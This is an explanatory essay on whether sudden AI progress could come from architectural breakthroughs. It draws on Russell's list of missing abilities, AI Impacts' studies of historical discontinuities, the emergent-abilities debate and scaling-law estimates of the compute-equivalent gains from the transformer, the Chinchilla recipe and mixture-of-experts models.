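# Architectural breakthroughs as a source of sudden AI progress, and the inventions that human-like language learning and planning may require

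## What an architectural breakthrough is and what counts as sudden progress

An architectural breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a new design for a neural network, or a new algorithm for training one, that makes possible something that more computing power alone had not. The standard example is the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. Since then, progress has come from a combination of bigger networks, more data, faster chips and better training methods. Researchers disagree about whether that combination is enough to match everything people can do, or whether some human abilities, such as learning a language from the amount of speech a child hears, require an invention that nobody has made yet. They also disagree about how quickly such an invention would improve AI. It might do so within weeks or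 months, before companies and governments had time to react, or gradually over years as engineers learned to use it.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Russell's list

Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, argues that the missing inventions could arrive without warning. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that superhuman AI still required several breakthroughs, and he used nuclear physics to show how hard breakthroughs are to predict. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning and, later that day, conceived the neutron chain reaction, in which one neutron hits a nucleus and frees two more, which then hit other nuclei. Russell wrote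 that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours".

Rutherford's speech is well documented. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable from London dated 11 September, includes the word "moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the fuller wording from *The Times*, in which Rutherford is discussing a particular method, the bombardment of nuclei with protons from a new accelerator, which really is hopeless as a source of power. The post also relays the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon. If Jenkin is right, the public dismissal is poor evidence of what the experts of 1933 could foresee.

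The date of Szilard's idea is less certain. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* gives 12 September, but Szilard later placed it only around the time of the meeting. The phrase "essentially solved" is harder to defend. Szilard knew of no element that would behave as his idea required. His 1934 patent application described reactions of carbon and beryllium that could not have worked, and the physicists he approached showed little interest. He did not know about uranium fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered only at the end of 1938. Enrico Fermi demonstrated the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech, as Wattenberg recounts in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (1993).

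So the story supports a narrower claim than Russell's phrase suggests. The idea that makes a seemingly hopeless problem approachable can come in a day, and the leading expert may give no hint of it the day before. Building a working device took most of a decade and required a second discovery, and until that discovery physicists had good reason to ignore Szilard. The lesson Russell drew was that people should prepare for success in AI, even though he thought it quite unlikely within the next few years.

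Which inventions did he think were missing? In an interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell named four abilities:

- understanding language in a real rather than a superficial way;
- learning concepts and theories cumulatively, so that a system uses what it knows to learn the next thing and does not start from scratch each time;
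- managing its own thinking, so that it spends computation on what is useful for the task;
- planning over long time scales, which requires a system to discover useful high-level actions.

Russell called the last the most important. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of separate muscle commands. People plan at dozens of levels, from a small turn of the wheel up to a week's project or a career, rather than one command at a time. He thought machines mostly could not create such levels for themselves.

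The list dates from 2019, before GPT-3 and before the public had used a chatbot built on a large language model. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell kept most of it. He wrote that language systems processed thousands of times more text than any human ever reads, yet their understanding was "brittle and often parrot-like". He expected the field to move back over the following decade towards modular systems built on logic and probability, and he quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's 1977 estimate of what the job needed: "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Since then, the field has had plenty of money and large-scale engineering, the Manhattan Project part of that estimate. All four items on the list need checking against the systems of late 2026, which are far more capable than any Russell had seen when he wrote.

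### Architectures, weights and scaling laws

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its architecture is the plan of that calculation, which specifies the network's parts and how information flows between them. The plan leaves many numbers, called weights, to be set by a procedure called the learning algorithm. A large language model has billions of weights or more. To train one, the algorithm usually feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so a model in use can draw only on what it learned in training and what is in its current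 input.

Two architectures can process the same sentence very differently. In "The keys that the old caretaker left in the kitchen drawer were rusty", for example, a network needs the information that the subject is plural to predict "were". An LSTM (long short-term memory, a design from 1997 and the leading one for language before the transformer) reads the words one at a time and rewrites a memory of fixed size after each. The information about the plural subject has to last through nine rewritings, from "that" to "drawer", while competing with everything else in the memory. A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every word. At "drawer", it compares that position with all the earlier ones and draws information from each according to its relevance, so "keys" is one step away however many words lie between. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so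 long texts take a lot of computation. In training, though, a transformer can process all the positions at once, while an LSTM must finish each word before it starts the next, and modern chips are built to do thousands of calculations side by side. Researchers who later compared the two designs found that the transformer's advantage grew with training compute.

Comparisons of that kind rest on scaling laws. For a given architecture, prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to the curve. A common form is

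L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where L is the error, C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Suppose b is 0.05, a round number for illustration. Ten times the compute then removes about 11 percent of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about a million times the compute.

A new architecture replaces the curve that a developer moves along by spending more. If the new design has a smaller a and the same b, the old design needs a fixed multiple of the compute, say five times, to match it at every size. That multiple is the compute-equivalent gain. If the new design has a larger b, the gain rises with the budget, so an invention that looked modest in a small experiment can be worth a great deal in a large company's training run. Whether an invention makes possible what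 compute alone had not therefore depends partly on money, because a developer can afford five times as much compute but not a million times as much. The formula predicts how well a network guesses the next word, but it does not directly show which tasks the network can do, so a jump in ability has to be measured separately.

### Sudden, fast, and on which measure

AI Impacts is a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement. If a score had been rising by 10 points a year and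 one invention lifts it 50 points above the expected value, the discontinuity is five years.

Its example is computer chess, where the best program's rating jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. A separate case study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, estimates a similar jump at four years and dates it to 2008. It also explains why even a clean-looking series needs care. The ratings came from a Swedish association that played programs against one another on standard hardware, and the association appears to have introduced a much faster computer and a much stronger program, Rybka, at the same time. Rating lists that had not changed their hardware also show a large jump around then, so software accounts for part of the increase. Both estimates fall below the 10 years that AI Impacts' wider survey, the *Discontinuous progress investigation*, required for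 a moderate discontinuity. The survey set the threshold for a large one at 100 years, and jumps of either size are rare.

The number of years also depends on how one extrapolates the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was several times heavier than any ship before it. Grace reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that this was a discontinuity of about 400 years if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. However, naval ships had been growing along a curve that steepened towards the vertical, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Any claim that an AI system is "years ahead of trend" also depends on which curve is used.

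A discontinuity is a jump off the trend, and progress can be very fast without one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with world economic output, which has grown ever faster over the last 10,000 years but fits a hyperbola. An AI that sped up AI research would be a borderline case. AI Impacts points out that each round of improvement would come only a little faster than the last, which is not strictly a discontinuity, though people living through it might not notice the difference. Grace counted 15 technologies whose rate of progress had changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, so a jump may matter less for its size than for the new rate of progress that begins with it. The intensity of artificial light, for instance, rose by about half a percent a year until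 the 1940s and then by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years.

Whether an invention counts as sudden progress also depends on what is measured. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, jumped to around 4,500 times. But Grace found that they were not clearly cheaper than conventional bombs for the same explosive power, so there may have been no discontinuity in cost.

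A sudden rise in a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, is different from a sudden rise in its usefulness in real work. One widely quoted benchmark figure is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for an AI as the human time needed rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small real improvement could take a model through the 2-to-30-minute range and look like sudden progress.

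Evidence from real work is scarcer and less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, gave its own staff's tasks to six models. None reached the standard the institute expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models from Anthropic, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot study of a single task, but it measured working hours, the unit in which a jump in real use would have to show.

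By December 2026 AI was strongest where a computer can check the answer. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeta function that had been open since 1859 and bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released some 700 further results in October. Skilled forecasters had put the chance of another problem of that rank being solved by the end of the year at 10 percent. In AI research itself, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor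 on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate the research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Models improved less on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The same article attributes the gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever earned a high score and is much harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

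## How one invention can produce a jump in capability

### One missing ability

Many tasks need several abilities at once, and a failure in any of them spoils the result. Suppose a task needs ten, and a system gets nine of them right 99 percent of the time but the tenth only 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is the product:

0.99^9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.009

Suppose a task requires ten independent abilities, and a system has nine that each work with probability 0.99 and a tenth that works with probability 0.01. The system will complete the task about once in 110 attempts. If an invention raises the tenth ability to 0.99, the success rate rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%, even though the other nine abilities haven't changed.

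The result depends heavily on the other nine abilities. If each were at 0.7, the same invention would raise the success rate to only about 4 percent, and a lot of ordinary improvement would still be needed. The tenth ability also has to improve all at once. If it rose gradually from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 0.5, the success rate would also rise gradually, to about 9 and then 46 percent.

People can also prevent a jump by supplying the ability a machine lacks. AI Impacts gives the example of navigation, which will not leap forward when cars drive themselves, because human drivers already navigate by computer. Some abilities are harder to combine with a person's. A human driver can't make use of a computer's very fast reactions if the computer can't drive safely, so those reactions go unused until the machine can do the whole job. By then they may be far above human level. Similarly, the first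 self-driving car that is safe enough for general use might be much better than any person at noticing bicycles.

Transatlantic flight shows the same pattern. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Planes grew faster every year, but none could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop, so ships kept the record for the crossing. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown finally had the range, and they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. In its survey of past technologies, AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled 351 years of progress. Range had been growing gradually, so the range needed for the crossing did not have to come from one invention. Grace adds that some such jumps are predictable. An unpowered missile has to reach about 7,000 knots to coast across the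 Atlantic, so the first one to make the distance was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Anyone who had followed the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

### One simple idea

AI Impacts describes another way a jump could happen, which it calls the "one algorithm" argument. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in a few steps, perhaps only one. If it is also very valuable, each step must bring a large gain. According to the argument, intelligence, or something close to it, is both simple and very valuable. One reason to think so is that evolution produced human intelligence relatively quickly. Another is that the mental moves that Go requires may be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. Some people think that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is already the algorithm. If they are right, the remaining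 work is mostly on hardware and adjustments. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a jump from a new idea only if the key idea is still missing.

AI Impacts finds the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. It would be persuaded if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions caused jumps more often than its survey suggests.

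The best-known evidence on the other side is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's DeepMind laboratory announced in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and they first trained on games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and learned only by playing against itself. At each move, it searched ahead using the network's estimates. Training then shifted the network towards the moves that the search had favoured and towards predicting the eventual winner, which improved the next round of searching. It was superhuman after three days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that computer Go had gone in about two years from never having come close to beating a professional to far beyond any human ("foom" means a sudden, runaway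 rise in an AI's ability). He had expected such speed mainly from AI that improves itself, but he argued that a better and simpler architecture had been enough in this case.

Go is an unusually favourable case. Its rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can generate as many practice games as the budget allows. Yudkowsky accepts that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. But he replies that humans took centuries to learn to play it well, and that the program played better without using anything they had learned.

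### Resources already in place

A new idea spreads faster if everything it needs already exists. A company that owns the chips, has collected the data and employs people who can write the code could start using a new learning algorithm within days. If the algorithm needs a different kind of chip, or data that nobody has collected, adoption could take years. Existing resources also affect who benefits. Yudkowsky suggested that if other laboratories could not quickly build their own AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's specialised chips, which were not generally available, or DeepMind's skill in making known ideas work.

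A large stock of chips turns an invention into a jump only if the new method gets far more out of the chips than the old method did, for example because its scaling law is steeper. AI Impacts compares AI with audio player software. A new player can be copied onto millions of machines at almost no cost, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Likewise, if extra hardware reliably brought outsized gains, developers would already have bought a great deal of it.

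Investment can also smooth out a jump before it happens. AI Impacts imagines that a gun firing at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times more useful than one firing just below that speed. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to cross the threshold. The first such gun would be much better than its predecessors but also much more expensive, so the speed of guns would jump while value for money might not. This reasoning assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is and roughly how to reach it. It therefore applies better to thresholds that more computing power will cross than to unexpected inventions, which nobody can invest in before someone has the idea. Nuclear weapons were one such invention. Physicists understood that a bomb was possible only when it was already worth a huge effort, and the United States then spent the equivalent of about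 $23 billion in 2018 money on building one.

### Abilities that start well above zero

The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, though it did not fly far, fast or high. Nobody had to start with an insect-sized plane and work up to that width. AI Impacts uses this example to introduce "starting high", the idea that a new kind of thing can have a substantial amount of some property from its first day. AGI would be a very new kind of thing, so it might start high on measures far more important than width.

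AI Impacts doubts that one invention would produce a sudden jump in AI capability. When a measure is important, people have usually been making progress on some broader version of it by other means. An AI with a new ability that transformed the economy would cause a jump in, for example, the rate at which firms turn resources into profit, and jumps in such broad measures are rare. Humans also show that general intelligence works in imperfect forms, so the first AGI could be far from the best possible one.

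The transatlantic telegraph is a difficult case for this objection. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. AI Impacts estimates the gain for a short message at 2,085 years of progress, on a measure that people had been trying to improve for centuries. But the cable was so slow that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. It also failed after about a month, and the next working cable took eight years. A new ability can therefore start out strong for one narrow use but weak for everything else, and be unreliable.

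### Jumps without an invention

A system's performance can jump even when each of its parts improves gradually. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^100. The last column below gives the task length, in steps, at which the system would succeed half the time.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
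|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | about 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | about 693 |

The improvement from 0.95 to 0.999 would add only about five percentage points on a test of single steps, but it turns almost certain failure on the long task into probable success. The formula assumes that the system cannot undo its mistakes. A system that notices and repairs them will do better, so learning to check its own work could lengthen the tasks it can handle even if it makes just as many mistakes.

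This kind of change could explain some sudden reversals of opinion. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that in October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." An agent that had just become reliable enough to finish whole jobs would produce that reaction without any new architecture, though we can't tell from one programmer's change of mind whether that happened.

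### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about a similar effect in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. They typically gave a model a few worked examples and then a new problem. On many tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then scored much better. The paper listed 137 such abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Prediction error had fallen smoothly over the same range of sizes, so developers could forecast that a larger model would be better in general, but not which new abilities it would have.

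Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that measures such as exact match, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer, show sharp jumps while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. For example, if a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. Counting only fully correct answers makes the ability seem to appear from almost nothing, even though counting correct digits would show steady progress.

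The scoring method does not explain every jump. The 2025 survey lists tasks on which scores jumped even under measures that give partial credit, including modular arithmetic, translation between French and English, and converting words into phonetic symbols. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in miniature models, so they do not require a large model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that the definition of emergence describes the shape of a graph and leaves out what happens inside the network. If researchers trained only large models, they would never see small ones fail and would have nothing to call emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use the word for abilities that nobody trained a model to have, whether or not those abilities appeared suddenly.

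An answer with one wrong digit is still wrong to someone who needs the sum, so the jump in usefulness can be real even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right. Their argument does change how predictable the jump is, because a developer can get some warning by tracking the probability of each digit, but very little by counting correct answers. These jumps appeared as models of broadly the same design grew larger, so a sudden new ability is not in itself a sign of an architectural breakthrough.

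### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' survey is the most systematic attempt to find out how common such jumps are. Its researchers collected inventions that might have caused one, found a measure of progress for each, and gathered historical data. They calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each data point was, then judged whether the trend was regular enough for a departure from it to mean much.

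Across 38 trends, they found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least a century. Many belonged to trends too irregular to support a firm conclusion. Only ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They include the telegraph cables and the first non-stop Atlantic flight, and these three others:

- **The Pyramid of Djoser**, built around 2650 BC, was 62.5 metres tall. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13.
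- **The Paris Gun**, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Its purpose was to frighten the people of Paris, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.
- **A ceramic superconductor** discovered in 1987 carried electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule this out above about 30 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7.

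The superconductor came from an unexpected scientific discovery, but the gun may have needed no new idea. Grace suggests that such a weapon had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building. The equivalent in AI would be a company spending many times the usual amount to train an ordinary model.

On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, clear discontinuity, or about 1 percent per decade. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these rates as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The average also covers long periods with little data. Most of the discontinuities they found date from after 1800, which may reflect better records, but the modern rate could also be higher than the average. Large jumps were rare but supplied about 14 percent of all the progress in the trends.

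Features of products, such as the size of ships, jumped far more often than other measures, with 4.6 discontinuities per trend against 0.7. That contrast is less general than it looks, because ship sizes and the heights of structures account for roughly half of the 88 discontinuities. Several famous inventions caused no jump in the measures that people cared about. Penicillin did not cause a discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, apparently because an older, much more unpleasant drug already worked about as well. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend covered only two years.

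AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely near AGI than in other technologies, and it called the question open. Grace wrote in 2020 that discontinuities were more common than she had thought.

### Hanson's case against lumpy progress

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion from research on innovation. He calls progress lumpy if it arrives in a few large packages. In 2018 he argued that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements. He counts nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions, but sees no sign that AI is one. A team that found a large enough lump could leap ahead of everyone else, but no team gets far in front if progress comes in small pieces from many places. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he applies the same idea to the mind, which he thinks depends on many tools, each useful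 for some purposes and none fully general.

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's view. By his account, Hanson had argued in an earlier debate between them that accumulated knowledge and specialised components would matter more than architecture, yet one laboratory had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and benefited from doing so. Hanson answered that a single large event is weak evidence of how common large events are, just as one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes happen. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

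Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. In most academic fields, a few papers get a large share of the citations, and the distribution has nearly the same shape across fields once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. If machine learning were lumpier than other fields, its citations should be more concentrated. Hanson soon noticed that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, every field would show the same curve, however lumpy its progress was.

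Hanson's 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?* discussed the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI would consist of many specialised services. The researcher Rohin Shah had objected that in deep learning, one network trained on a whole task tends to beat a system assembled from parts, as had already happened in vision and language. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure and that broader ones would need more. Large language models have since provided some support for both views. A single network now translates, writes code and proves theorems, which is closer to what Shah expected. But these networks learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so the accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without proved very useful to them.

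One reader replied to Hanson with the example of the first atomic bomb. Its development took many small improvements, none of which produced an explosion on its own, but together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Even if Hanson is right that most innovations are small, they could together produce a sudden jump in capability. His citation test would not detect such a jump, since no single contribution needs to stand out.

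## What the transformer and later inventions changed, in numbers

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether progress in AI comes from a few large ideas or from many small ones. For language models, researchers can test this directly by training an old design and a new one on the same text and measuring how much more compute the old one needs to do as well. The results so far favour a few large ideas. The move to the transformer and a better way of dividing a training budget between model size and data seem to account for most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023. Both became more valuable as developers spent more on compute.

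### Why an invention's advantage can grow

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of training compute rather than a single number. If an old method trained with compute C reaches a certain error, and a new method reaches the same error with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that budget. A claim that an invention is "worth 10 times" gives the gain at only one budget.

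Scaling laws determine how f behaves. Write the error above the floor as a · C^(−α) for the old method and b · C^(−β) for the new one. The new method gets only C/f, so the two errors match when

a · C^(−α) = b · (C/f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the gain doesn't depend on C. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the gain grows as C^(1/6), so each thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 3.2. An invention that gives a 5-fold gain on a university's compute budget would then give a 50-fold gain on a budget a million times larger. The constant factor in the gain can also be so small that the new method does worse than the old one in any experiment a small team can afford.

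### The LSTM against the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same collection of web text. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million weights, and the transformers had 1.6 to 29 million. They separately tuned each design's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the errors and fitted curves of the kind above. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer.

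The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the error within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute that notable models used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. With these exponents, the gain nearly doubles for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. If the curves also hold at lower compute, they cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would have been the better choice.

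The refinements engineers added to the transformer after 2017 had much less effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without four of them, including a newer way of encoding each word's position, and its exponent was nearly the same, at 0.089. Removing refinements one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.55 times, but removing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33 times. The team compares removing a single refinement to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Tests that remove one part at a time therefore make each part look more important than it was.

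Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar contrast. Three small refinements together gave a 3.5-fold gain on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, while his team estimated from the literature that the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

### Dividing a budget between size and data

The other large change involved no new architecture. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under the team's formula, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text.

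Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla trained on four times as much text and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts the figure for Gopher and GPT-3 at one or two. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other groups have since confirmed that size and data should grow together, though one of them found that better text lowers the best ratio of tokens to weights.

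This gain also grows with compute, because the two recipes are nearly the same at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and diverge at larger sizes. That helps explain why the mistake lasted until 2022. Steve Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the error did little harm until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

### From 3,360 times to 22,000 times

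Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, they estimated gains of 352 times from the transformer, 3.7 times from the Chinchilla recipe and 2.6 times from everything else they included, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times. Because gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, so two inventions worth 10 times each would contribute equally to a total of 100 times. By this measure, the transformer supplied 72 percent of the total gain, and the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe together supplied 88 percent.

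These figures come from the current version of the study, but commentators often quote an earlier one. For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, gives a total of 21,400 times, though that figure covers the period up to 2025 rather than 2023.

The study was meant to explain an even larger gain, of 22,000 times, which is extrapolated from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the publication date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000 figure. They call the extrapolation naive, and their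 data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000 times. They estimate the gain from the transformer alone at 7.2 times, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

The two studies differ partly because Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that efficiency improves over time at the same rate for models of every size. Developers also spent more on compute each year, so if the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with compute, the formula can wrongly attribute the widening to new algorithms. Byrnes imagines a world in which everyone adopts the transformer in 2018, invents nothing else and trains larger models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the method would show tenfold algorithmic progress, although no algorithm had improved. One reader objected that models of different sizes appeared in the same year, which should in principle make it possible to separate the effects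 of time and compute, but conceded that the two rose together so closely that the results are very noisy.

Gundlach and colleagues give an example of the same problem using a series of ever-larger transformers. The series' efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, but its gain over an ordinary transformer doesn't rise at all.

A separate bias may inflate the estimate further. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that firms with the most data probably also have the best algorithms, so a statistical model can attribute the effect of one to the other. His first rough correction suggests that Ho and colleagues' method overstates the rate of progress about ninefold.

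Gundlach and colleagues' own total is also uncertain. Their largest transformer had 29 million weights, whereas large language models have billions or more. Their experiments stopped at around 10^17 or 10^18 operations, so the total depends on the curves holding for another four or five powers of ten. If the difference between the two exponents is a quarter smaller or larger than they measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, though the two large changes still supply most of it. Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold study, calls the extrapolation heroic in the Epoch AI newsletter post *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), but he thinks the experiments lend considerable weight to the idea that gains depend on scale.

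The comparison also uses only one kind of LSTM, with a single layer. A two-layer version did worse, but few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. But the training passages were only 128 tokens long, so the transformer had little chance to benefit from its direct access to distant text. All these figures measure errors in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, rather than the usefulness of a finished system.

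### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses all its weights on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore hold many more weights without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant gain of 2 times for this design from earlier research instead of testing it themselves.

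Newer experiments suggest that the gain is larger and grows with compute:

- Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran more than 100 experiments on models with up to 3.7 billion weights. They estimate a gain of 20 times at 10^20 operations and more than 40 times beyond 10^25.
- Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion weights at the Chinese company Ant Group. They predicted a gain of more than 7 times at 10^22 operations.
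- *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports an average gain of about 3 times between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 operations, also rising with compute.

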